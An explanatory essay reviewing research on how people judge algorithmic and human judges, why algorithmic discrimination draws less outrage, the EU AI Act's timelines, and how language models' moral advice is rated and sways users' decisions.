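American judges who see a risk score still decide the case themselves, but legal scholars have also tested how people would react if a machine decided it. They mainly ask whether people would find the procedure fair even when the decision went against them. This matters to courts because people who think a procedure was fair are more likely to accept the result and obey the law, according to the research that *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) builds on.

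### Three cases with human and artificial judges

In the first of two experiments, 1,710 people, sampled to match the US population, read about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who loses one of three cases. In the mildest, he loses in arbitration over a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In another, the court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the most serious, he waves a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and receives the maximum sentence of 15 years.

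Each participant read one version, in which either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, made the decision. The versions also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that the algorithm could then evaluate his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was easy to follow, the decision was based on a flowchart that anyone could retrace to see how a different fact would have changed the result. Otherwise, the reasoning was described as rigorous but too complex to explain in simple terms.

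Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. The averages below follow from the published regression.

| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

Overall, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. Chen and colleagues found no reliable difference in this gap between cases, although refund decisions depend on plain facts and sentencing depends on moral judgment. But the gap was widest for sentencing, and the experiment was too small to rule out a true gap about two thirds of a point wider for sentencing than for refunds.

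The type of case affected how fair the procedure seemed more than the type of judge did. Participants thought a human arbitrator's procedure for refusing a refund was less fair than an algorithm's procedure for sending John to prison for 15 years. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, which the retailer in this story had written into its terms of purchase.

### How far better procedure closes the gap

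The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 participants. The algorithm scored 0.578 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.287 on average, and reasoning that people could follow raised them by 0.295. Together, these improvements cancel the algorithm's disadvantage almost exactly:

$$-0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 \approx 0$$

An algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned by flowchart seemed about as fair as a human who did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

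The comparison is lopsided, however, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her reasoning.

| Procedure | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning too complex to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 |

The human judge gained at least as much from each improvement as the algorithm did, so a court that already hears defendants and explains its decisions would still seem less fair if it replaced its judges with software. Offsetting this loss of perceived fairness is more promising where people get no hearing because human judges are too expensive, provided the software is cheaper.

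A drawback of transparent rules is that people can exploit them. Chen and colleagues imagine a robot judge that fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily because such cars tend to go faster. A reckless driver could avoid the higher fine by painting her red car black, without slowing down.

The gap in the bail experiment is about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 1.61 standard deviations for parole in Bigman and Gray's study. One reason may be that Bigman and Gray's parole computer had no particular knowledge of parole, while Chen and colleagues described a specialist algorithm. The two studies also asked different questions. Someone can agree that an algorithm followed a fair procedure and still think it shouldn't decide who goes to jail.

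### Being heard

A hearing can make a decision more accurate, because the defendant may know something that isn't in the file. But people value a hearing even when they have little chance of changing the result. Chen and colleagues explain this with earlier research on procedural justice: when a court lets someone speak, it acknowledges her as a member of the community with a view of her own. She must also feel that someone is listening, so a hearing that she recognises as a sham doesn't have this effect.

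People rated the algorithm as fairer when it held a hearing. This is contrary to what one might expect from a feature on robot judges in *The Nation* (2026), which argues that they merely compute and can't reproduce the feeling of having one's argument listened to.

Chen and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to examine why the algorithm seemed less fair. Its perceived inaccuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and doubts that it had considered all the facts accounted for 27 per cent. A perceived failure to understand John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and the belief that he had less opportunity to argue his case accounted for only 2 per cent. A hearing made both judges seem fairer, so having a say can matter a great deal even though it explains little of the gap between them.

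The result is weaker evidence against *The Nation*'s objection than it looks. Participants were onlookers guessing how John felt, and they had read that the algorithm could assess his emotions. A real defendant talking to a computer might not believe that. The analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the fairness ratings and the beliefs that might explain them, which Chen and colleagues call a strong assumption that nobody can verify.

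They expect the gap to shrink, or even reverse, as people learn that algorithms are more accurate. But participants had already read that the algorithm was very accurate, and they still rated it less accurate than the human. Bigman and Gray's experiments on expertise suggest that evidence of an algorithm's accuracy may persuade people only when they can compare it directly with a human's record.

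People may trust an algorithmic judge less when a case is emotionally complex. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2022), about 600 participants judged simple, technically complex or emotionally complex cases. They trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one, with average ratings of 6.64 and 5.71, a medium-sized difference. Their trust in the algorithm was lower for emotionally complex cases than for simple ones, but technical complexity made no detectable difference. The effect of emotional complexity was small and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against the finding by Chen and colleagues that the gap is similar across cases.

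### Human judges who review a machine's recommendation

Courts mostly use AI to assist judges, and people seem much happier with this than with AI judges. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, again about arbitration, bail and sentencing. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, participants found the procedure as fair as one with no algorithm. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much as they viewed human ones, but rated AI judges as less fair in both their procedure and their treatment of people.

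Worryingly, even a minimal review reassured people in the 2026 experiments. Suppose an algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 20 defendants out of 100. A judge who studies every file might release ten of them, while a judge who only glances at the recommendation might release none. If the public finds both courts equally fair, it won't press the second judge to read the files. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the risk that token oversight can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

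Language models could make careful review harder. Mazaraki and Honcharuk (2025), in *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, describe courts testing them for legal research, help with drafting, removing names from documents and sorting cases. A judge who receives a risk score still has to write her own reasons, but a language model can supply those too. Its reasons may be easy to read without showing how the model reached its answer. Unlike the flowchart in the 2022 experiments, they would not let anyone trace a decision back to the facts.

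Mazaraki and Honcharuk also warn that models trained on past judgments inherit, and sometimes amplify, the biases in those judgments. *JustEva* (2025) presents a toolkit for testing language models on legal tasks and reports significant fairness problems in the models tested. A litigant is unlikely to notice such a bias in her own case, because it shows up only when someone compares many cases.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

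When a bias comes to light, people tend to be less angry if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a person. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested this in eight studies, mainly about hiring, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

The researchers based their story on a real case. Amazon built a program to screen job applications, but it marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it. In the story, a technology company called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers. An auditor traces the problem to the first stage of screening, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm gives women fewer stars than men.

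In the study that tested outrage most directly, 770 participants, after exclusions, rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination. The ratings averaged 73.4 out of 100 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm (d = 0.42). The first 240 participants had shown no significant difference, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after a nonsignificant result can produce false positives, but the researchers disclosed and preregistered the extension, and the final difference is far too large to result from that. They also found the effect in five further studies, in which the human or the algorithm made the hiring decision itself.

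| Discrimination by | Participants | Difference in outrage (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 122 | 0.80 |
| Age | 241 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 241 | 0.46 |
| Gender, sample resembling the UK population | 1,503 | 0.26 |
| Race | 240 | 0.39 |

The smallest effect comes from the largest and most representative sample, so it is probably the best guide to the general public. Its d of 0.26 means that about 60 per cent of those who read about the human were more outraged than the average person who read about the algorithm. People do object to biased algorithms, but somewhat less than to biased humans.

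### Why people are less outraged

Bigman and colleagues think the difference comes from perceived prejudice. When a manager rejects a qualified woman, people may suspect that he dislikes women or doesn't want them in skilled jobs. They are less likely to suspect an algorithm of such motives, because they think it has less of a mind. In the study of 770 people, perceived prejudice averaged 74.7 for the specialist and 59.4 for the algorithm, and in a mediation analysis it accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

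As with Bigman and Gray's ratings of mind, the influence could also run the other way, with outrage leading people to perceive prejudice. But another of the eight studies experimentally varied the apparent prejudice. Participants were more outraged by a biased algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. This supports the explanation and also shows that people will look for someone with a motive behind the algorithm's bias if the story includes such a person.

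This explanation also helps reconcile these results with the harsher judgments people make of self-driving cars. People object to a biased hiring decision in large part because they suspect a bad motive, but they don't suspect a driver of wanting to hit a pedestrian, so this suspicion doesn't make a human driver's crash look worse than a self-driving car's.

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found the opposite in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. Across four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought that an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who discriminated in the same way. The abstract of this conference poster doesn't explain the reversal. The poster is weaker evidence than the published studies and their replications, but it comes partly from the same research group and suggests that the result depends on details of the scenario that nobody has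 yet identified.

### Pressure on companies

Outrage leads people to boycott companies, demand punishment and organise for change. If a company replaces a biased recruiter with an algorithm trained on his past decisions, the algorithm may reject the same women while the company faces less anger. The harm could even grow, since an algorithm can reject many thousands of applicants, compared with hundreds for one recruiter.

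Bigman and colleagues found that people were also less likely to hold the organisation responsible or find it legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. Laypeople's views could influence juries and the politicians who write the law, even though laypeople don't decide what the law requires. People also gave a company less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm, rather than its employees, had achieved the reduction. Public opinion therefore gives companies a weaker incentive both to correct a biased algorithm and to build a fair one.

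Greater expertise may not solve this problem. In a study of more than 150 Norwegian technology workers, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. The study of the sexist programmers suggests it would help more if journalists and regulators reported who built the system, what data they used and who decided to keep it running.

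### People who expect humans to be biased

People who expect unfair treatment from humans may see an algorithm as an improvement. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, studied this in medicine, where black and low-income Americans are more likely to die from many diseases. They report that the threat of such inequality makes people more willing to let an algorithm decide. Bonnefon and colleagues cite this study, Jago and Laurin (2022) and several others as growing evidence that the groups most at risk of biased human decisions may be the least averse to machines. They suggest that these groups are worried enough about human decisions to risk letting a machine decide.

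Research on courts shows a similar pattern. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), an earlier summary of the 2026 experiments, reports that black participants also found an artificial judge less fair than a human one, but by a significantly smaller margin than white participants did. In the final version, human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed the gap in perceived fairness between artificial and human judges completely for white participants and for conservatives, but only partly for black liberals. Both results would make sense if some black participants have less confidence in human judges, since human review would then reassure them less.

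Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees, and found that human decisions seemed less fair in policing. Suspicion of police officers could explain this, but so could other differences between the settings.

### When the algorithm shares the bias

These preferences are a poor reason to introduce an algorithm that nobody has tested. Suppose a woman believes that recruiters reject 30 in every 100 qualified women because of their sex, and expects an algorithm to reject only 10. Her preference is sensible, but if engineers trained the algorithm on those recruiters' decisions, it may reject 30 as well. An employer could then truthfully report that women had asked for the algorithm, even though they wanted fewer unfair rejections.

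It is hard to keep bias out of training data. An employer might train an algorithm to predict who will stay in the job, which seems neutral. But if women have been leaving because the workplace is sexist, the algorithm will mark down female applicants for the employer's failings.

Bonnefon and colleagues think that anyone deploying such a system should take account of the people it might harm and trust their experience of discrimination. They also ask whether those people know enough about the algorithm to have an informed opinion of it. An organisation can address both points by measuring how the algorithm and the current human decision-makers treat each group, and publishing the results, before asking the affected groups what they prefer. Someone who has faced biased judges knows that experience best, but she can't learn from it the error rates of software she has never encountered.

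Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably test a judge for racial bias by giving her two cases that differ only in the defendant's race. A tester can do this with an algorithm, and engineers can often correct any bias she finds. This gives algorithms an advantage over human judges, but only if their owners allow the test. Courts can't assume they will, as Northpointe's secrecy about the COMPAS formula shows.

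### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if a court uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to the facts of a case. Systems that only help with administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The Act also generally classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk.

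High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must examine the training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight requirement matters because the public seems satisfied with a token review and may not demand a better one.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and hiring. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Until December 2027, European courts can try out such tools without the Act's checks for bias, although other laws on data protection and fair trials still apply.

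## Language models as moral advisers

A chatbot becomes a moral adviser when someone asks it a moral question, such as whether to report her brother to the police. No institution has to approve this use, whereas a hospital must adopt an organ-matching algorithm, and a court a risk score, before either can affect anyone. Myers and Everett point out that OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to give moral advice. But a language model can discuss almost anything in ordinary sentences, and its training data can include centuries of writing on ethics.

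It is hard to tell how often people ask language models for moral advice. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) classed 1.9 per cent of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) gives a total of about a billion messages a day, which would put some 19 million in that category. This is only a rough indication, because many of those messages probably have little to do with right and wrong, while some messages about work or health do.

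### How people rate the advice

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, with 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. The students and the model explained why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers paired the best student answer with GPT-4's first answer. They then asked 286 Americans to compare the two on ten qualities, without telling them that a machine had written any of the answers.

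A participant's score for each quality could range from −10, if she preferred GPT-4 on all ten acts, to +10, if she preferred the student on all ten. A score of −3 means that she preferred GPT-4 on three more acts than she preferred the student. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, and −1 each for trustworthiness, fairness and virtue. Participants saw no clear difference in compassion.

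Only seven participants guessed that a machine was involved. Once the researchers had told them, 80 per cent picked out the machine's answers more than half the time, and many said they recognised them by their wording and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. Such differences may also have affected the ratings, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's advantage to its style. The study also used cases such as armed robbery, on which few people need advice, so it measured how well a model explains familiar judgments more than how well it handles a hard decision.

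*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, on questions that readers had sent to The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They thought GPT-4o's advice was more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would treat such findings with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

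GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the columns, so its advice could have drawn on Appiah's own. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 only dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed it one of Appiah's replies, so that its style would resemble his. People who didn't know the sources preferred GPT-4's advice in 57 per cent of the comparisons. A small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, and a group of MBA students chose it 51.3 per cent of the time, both too close to half to rule out chance.

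### Why people still distrust the adviser

In four studies of 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, Myers and Everett told participants who was advising them. In the first study, an adviser said, for example, whether a man should smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding people hidden in a cellar. Some participants read that the adviser was a human expert and others that it was artificial, but both groups read the same recommendation and short justification. Participants trusted the artificial adviser less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following its advice.

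Participants still distrusted the artificial adviser when they agreed with its advice. They were less confident that they would agree with it on the next problem than they were after agreeing with a human adviser, and seemed to think it had been right by luck.

Participants also distrusted human and artificial advisers who recommended using one person's death to save others. This distrust remained after Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the recommendation. The second study added gentler dilemmas, such as whether a man should give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants also had less trust in advisers who favoured the malaria charity, but in these dilemmas the distrust largely reflected disagreement with the advice.

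The last study tested what people expect of a machine. Participants read about an armed man who would blow up an office unless an employee killed a colleague. In the first version, the employee was a man and the killing would save five people. The second version made the employee a woman, and the third raised the number saved to 1,000. Four advisers judged all three versions, and the researchers did not identify them as human or artificial. One always recommended killing, one never did, one recommended it only to save 1,000 people, and one recommended it only when the employee was a woman.

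Of the participants, 48.5 per cent picked the adviser who always recommended killing as the one most likely to be a machine, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Participants most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing and least trusted the one who was swayed by the employee's sex. People therefore seem more inclined to imagine artificial advisers as strict utilitarians than as erratic.

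These results are compatible with the high ratings from people who didn't know the source, because someone can find advice helpful and still distrust the adviser. The raters in the comparisons with students and with Appiah judged finished texts, while Myers and Everett's participants used only a sentence of reasoning to judge an adviser, including how it would handle problems they hadn't seen yet. Many of their dilemmas were also about killing, where people are especially wary of utilitarian advice.

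Meincke and colleagues brought the two situations together in an experiment with 642 participants, again using questions from The Ethicist.

| What participants saw | Share of choices that favoured the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma, but no advice | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

Naming the sources lowered preference for the AI's advice by 6.9 percentage points. Because the texts were identical, this is a fair measure of the label's effect alone. The 19.4-point gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because the groups answered different questions. People who saw no advice said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which advice was more useful to the reader. Someone could find the chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that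 the different questions may explain part of the gap.

Outside experiments, people who distrust chatbots don't have to ask them for advice. People who do ask are therefore probably more receptive to the advice than the average participant in an experiment.

### Whether the advice changes decisions

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked in various wordings two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then gave each participant one of six answers from ChatGPT, followed by either the trolley dilemma or a version in which someone must push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

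Participants who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who had read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority view. The advice had a similar effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unspecified moral adviser, though ChatGPT's influence looked somewhat weaker in the bridge version (p = 0.054).

Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67 per cent thought the same of the other participants. The experiment assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have started with similar views. If people knew how far the advice had moved them, the judgments they said they would have made without it should also have been similar across groups. But these judgments leaned clearly towards the advice each person had read.

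A weakness is that the analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues had planned this exclusion, but people who barely noticed the advice were presumably less affected by it, so the average effect on everyone who saw it is probably smaller than the reported effect.

Ikeda (2024) studied 1,925 participants in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* and found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to sway, but people's trust in AI was unrelated to how much it influenced them. The distrust that Myers and Everett found may therefore protect people less than one would expect.

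In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people conform to a machine as they do to a group. They assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and who all gave the same unpopular answer to 12 of the dilemmas. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice that they thought was an AI. One of these groups heard only answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of reasoning.

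Lower scores on the study's conformity index mean more conformity. The average score was 1.12 for people with six human companions, 1.23 for those who heard the machine's reasons, and 1.56 for those who heard only its answers. The machine seems to have been more persuasive when it gave reasons (d = 0.80). In the video calls with human companions, 56 per cent of the answers people gave aloud differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6 per cent among people who heard the machine's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people complied outwardly with the human group, whereas the machine changed their minds.

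The study doesn't establish this, though it would be an important finding. The paper describes the index as the distance between a participant's answers and "predicted" ones based on the group that heard nobody. On that description, a low number would mean that someone answered like people under no influence, which is the opposite of conformity. The paper also doesn't specify whether the index uses spoken or written answers, which differed more than half the time in the video calls. With about 40 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference between the six humans and the reasoning machine doesn't show that they were equally influential. Nobody checked whether participants still held their new views a week later.

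### How the models answer moral questions

If a model's advice varies at random, as ChatGPT's did in 2022, its effects partly cancel out across many users, whereas a consistent bias pushes them all the same way. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two such biases. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering no.

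A bias towards answering no makes a chatbot's advice depend on how someone phrases the question. Suppose a man asks whether he should move his mother into a care home, and the chatbot says no. If he had asked whether he should keep looking after her himself, it might have said no again, giving him the opposite advice.

A model that favours inaction will often give the deontological answer in a sacrificial dilemma, even though people expect machines to be utilitarian. The model may also advise against acting when nobody's life is at stake, so it isn't necessarily applying a principle against killing.

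*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested how models deal with loyalty. The researchers described someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and varied how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They put 1,296 prompts to each of six models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. A third of the prompts asked whether it is right to report the crime, a third whether people do report it, and a third whether the model itself would.

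On average, the models rated reporting as right more than 90 per cent of the time and chose it about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. In a case where a best friend burgles a house, for instance, o3-mini answered that reporting him is right because burglary can harm others, but that loyalty may well keep people from reporting him.

The researchers call this an inconsistency and worry that such advice will seem detached from how people live, but a woman can consistently expect most people to protect a brother and still report her own. An adviser that recommended whatever most people do would also be of little use. A better criticism is that the culprit's closeness had little effect on the models' answers about what is right. In many cultures, loyalty to family is a duty, and someone who sees it that way may get advice from a chatbot that presents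 it only as a temptation.

The study is a limited guide to the advice models give. A model might answer that it would report a crime, but answer differently when a worried user asks about her own brother. The researchers also had no large set of human answers for comparison, though the models' predictions tracked four annotators' judgments fairly well in a check on 80 scenarios. Companies have since released stronger models, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

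### What an advisory role leaves to the human

Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a doctor to make the final decision with a machine's advice, and courts defend risk scores on the ground that a judge still decides. An advisory role does leave people the important power to reject the advice. Judges in Virginia often departed from the risk scores they were given. But they had legal training, knew the details of the case and had firm views about young offenders, and the scores came with no argument for following them.

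People who ask a chatbot for moral advice are often undecided, and it gives them reasons in fluent prose. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes how displays of emotion, personal opinions and confidence can make a model seem more human to its users, particularly when they want moral advice. The participants who read ChatGPT's views on the trolley dilemma were free to choose their own answers, but many adopted the view they had been randomly shown, mostly without realising it. Even when a machine only advises and a human decides, the judgment behind the decision may therefore come largely from the machine.

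This isn't always bad, because people ask for advice hoping to learn something. It is more worrying when the advice is biased and many people get it from the same source. If a million people asked one model about similar problems and its bias changed one decision in 20, 50,000 decisions would shift in the same direction.

Telling users that their adviser is a machine seems to help little. Krügel and colleagues suggest teaching people to ask the chatbot for arguments on the other side as well. It might also help users to write down their own answer before asking, so that they can notice any change. Meincke and colleagues worry instead that distrust of AI may keep people from good advice. They suggest that organisations could let users consider the arguments before learning who made them, though they admit this raises questions about manipulation. People already underestimate how much advice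 affects them, and concealing its source, even briefly, would remove one reason to examine it carefully.

Other people will probably hold a user responsible for what she does, even if a language model's advice influenced her. Myers and Everett's participants blamed someone more for following an artificial adviser than for following the same advice from a human. For example, a woman who regrets reporting her brother can expect less sympathy if she acted on a chatbot's advice than if she acted on a priest's.

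### Whose values the advice should follow

MedEthEx, an early attempt at a moral adviser, learned from a single medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly the options affected the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. She also said which option was right, and the program worked out a rule that reproduced her verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, because it needed one verdict for every case. Language models learn from millions of people who disagree, but their developers still have to decide whose views the advice should reflect.

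Language models could base their moral advice on what most people think. Current models may not predict this precisely enough, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). Two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

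A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's and still differ from them, because correlation doesn't measure how extreme the ratings are. If people rate three acts at 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect. The two models tended to exaggerate in this way, rating bad acts worse and good acts better than people did. An adviser that does this could make a white lie sound like a betrayal. Even if a model reports the majority view accurately, that view may be prejudiced, and it would be little help to someone who wants to know what her minority religion requires of her.

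An adviser could also follow the user's own values. It could show a man that he condemns his colleagues for things he excuses in himself. But Myers and Everett argue that a main attraction of artificial advisers is their impartiality, which they lose if they merely repeat what the user already thinks. The user's values may also be hard to determine, since people who compared kidney patients often changed their answers from one session to the next.

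Krügel and colleagues would prefer chatbots not to take a side, and ideally to present arguments for both. This makes it less likely that one argument will sway users by chance, but users may find such answers less helpful. In four of the dilemmas from The Ethicist, people were less inclined to choose the AI after seeing its advice than before. In those cases, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Balance can also be inappropriate, for example when a user asks whether to rob a stranger. A chatbot could answer plainly where nearly everyone agrees and set out several views where reasonable people differ, but somebody must then decide which questions belong in each group.

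*Collective Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well in language and mathematics.

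The project was less suited to settling moral disagreements. Participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic left out rules that divided them. One of these rules said an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another said roughly the reverse. Omitting both avoids imposing one group's view on the other, but it leaves open the question that most clearly separates a utilitarian adviser from a deontological one. Users who ask about a conflict between the common good and individual rights will still get an answer, which will depend on training choices that the public never voted on.
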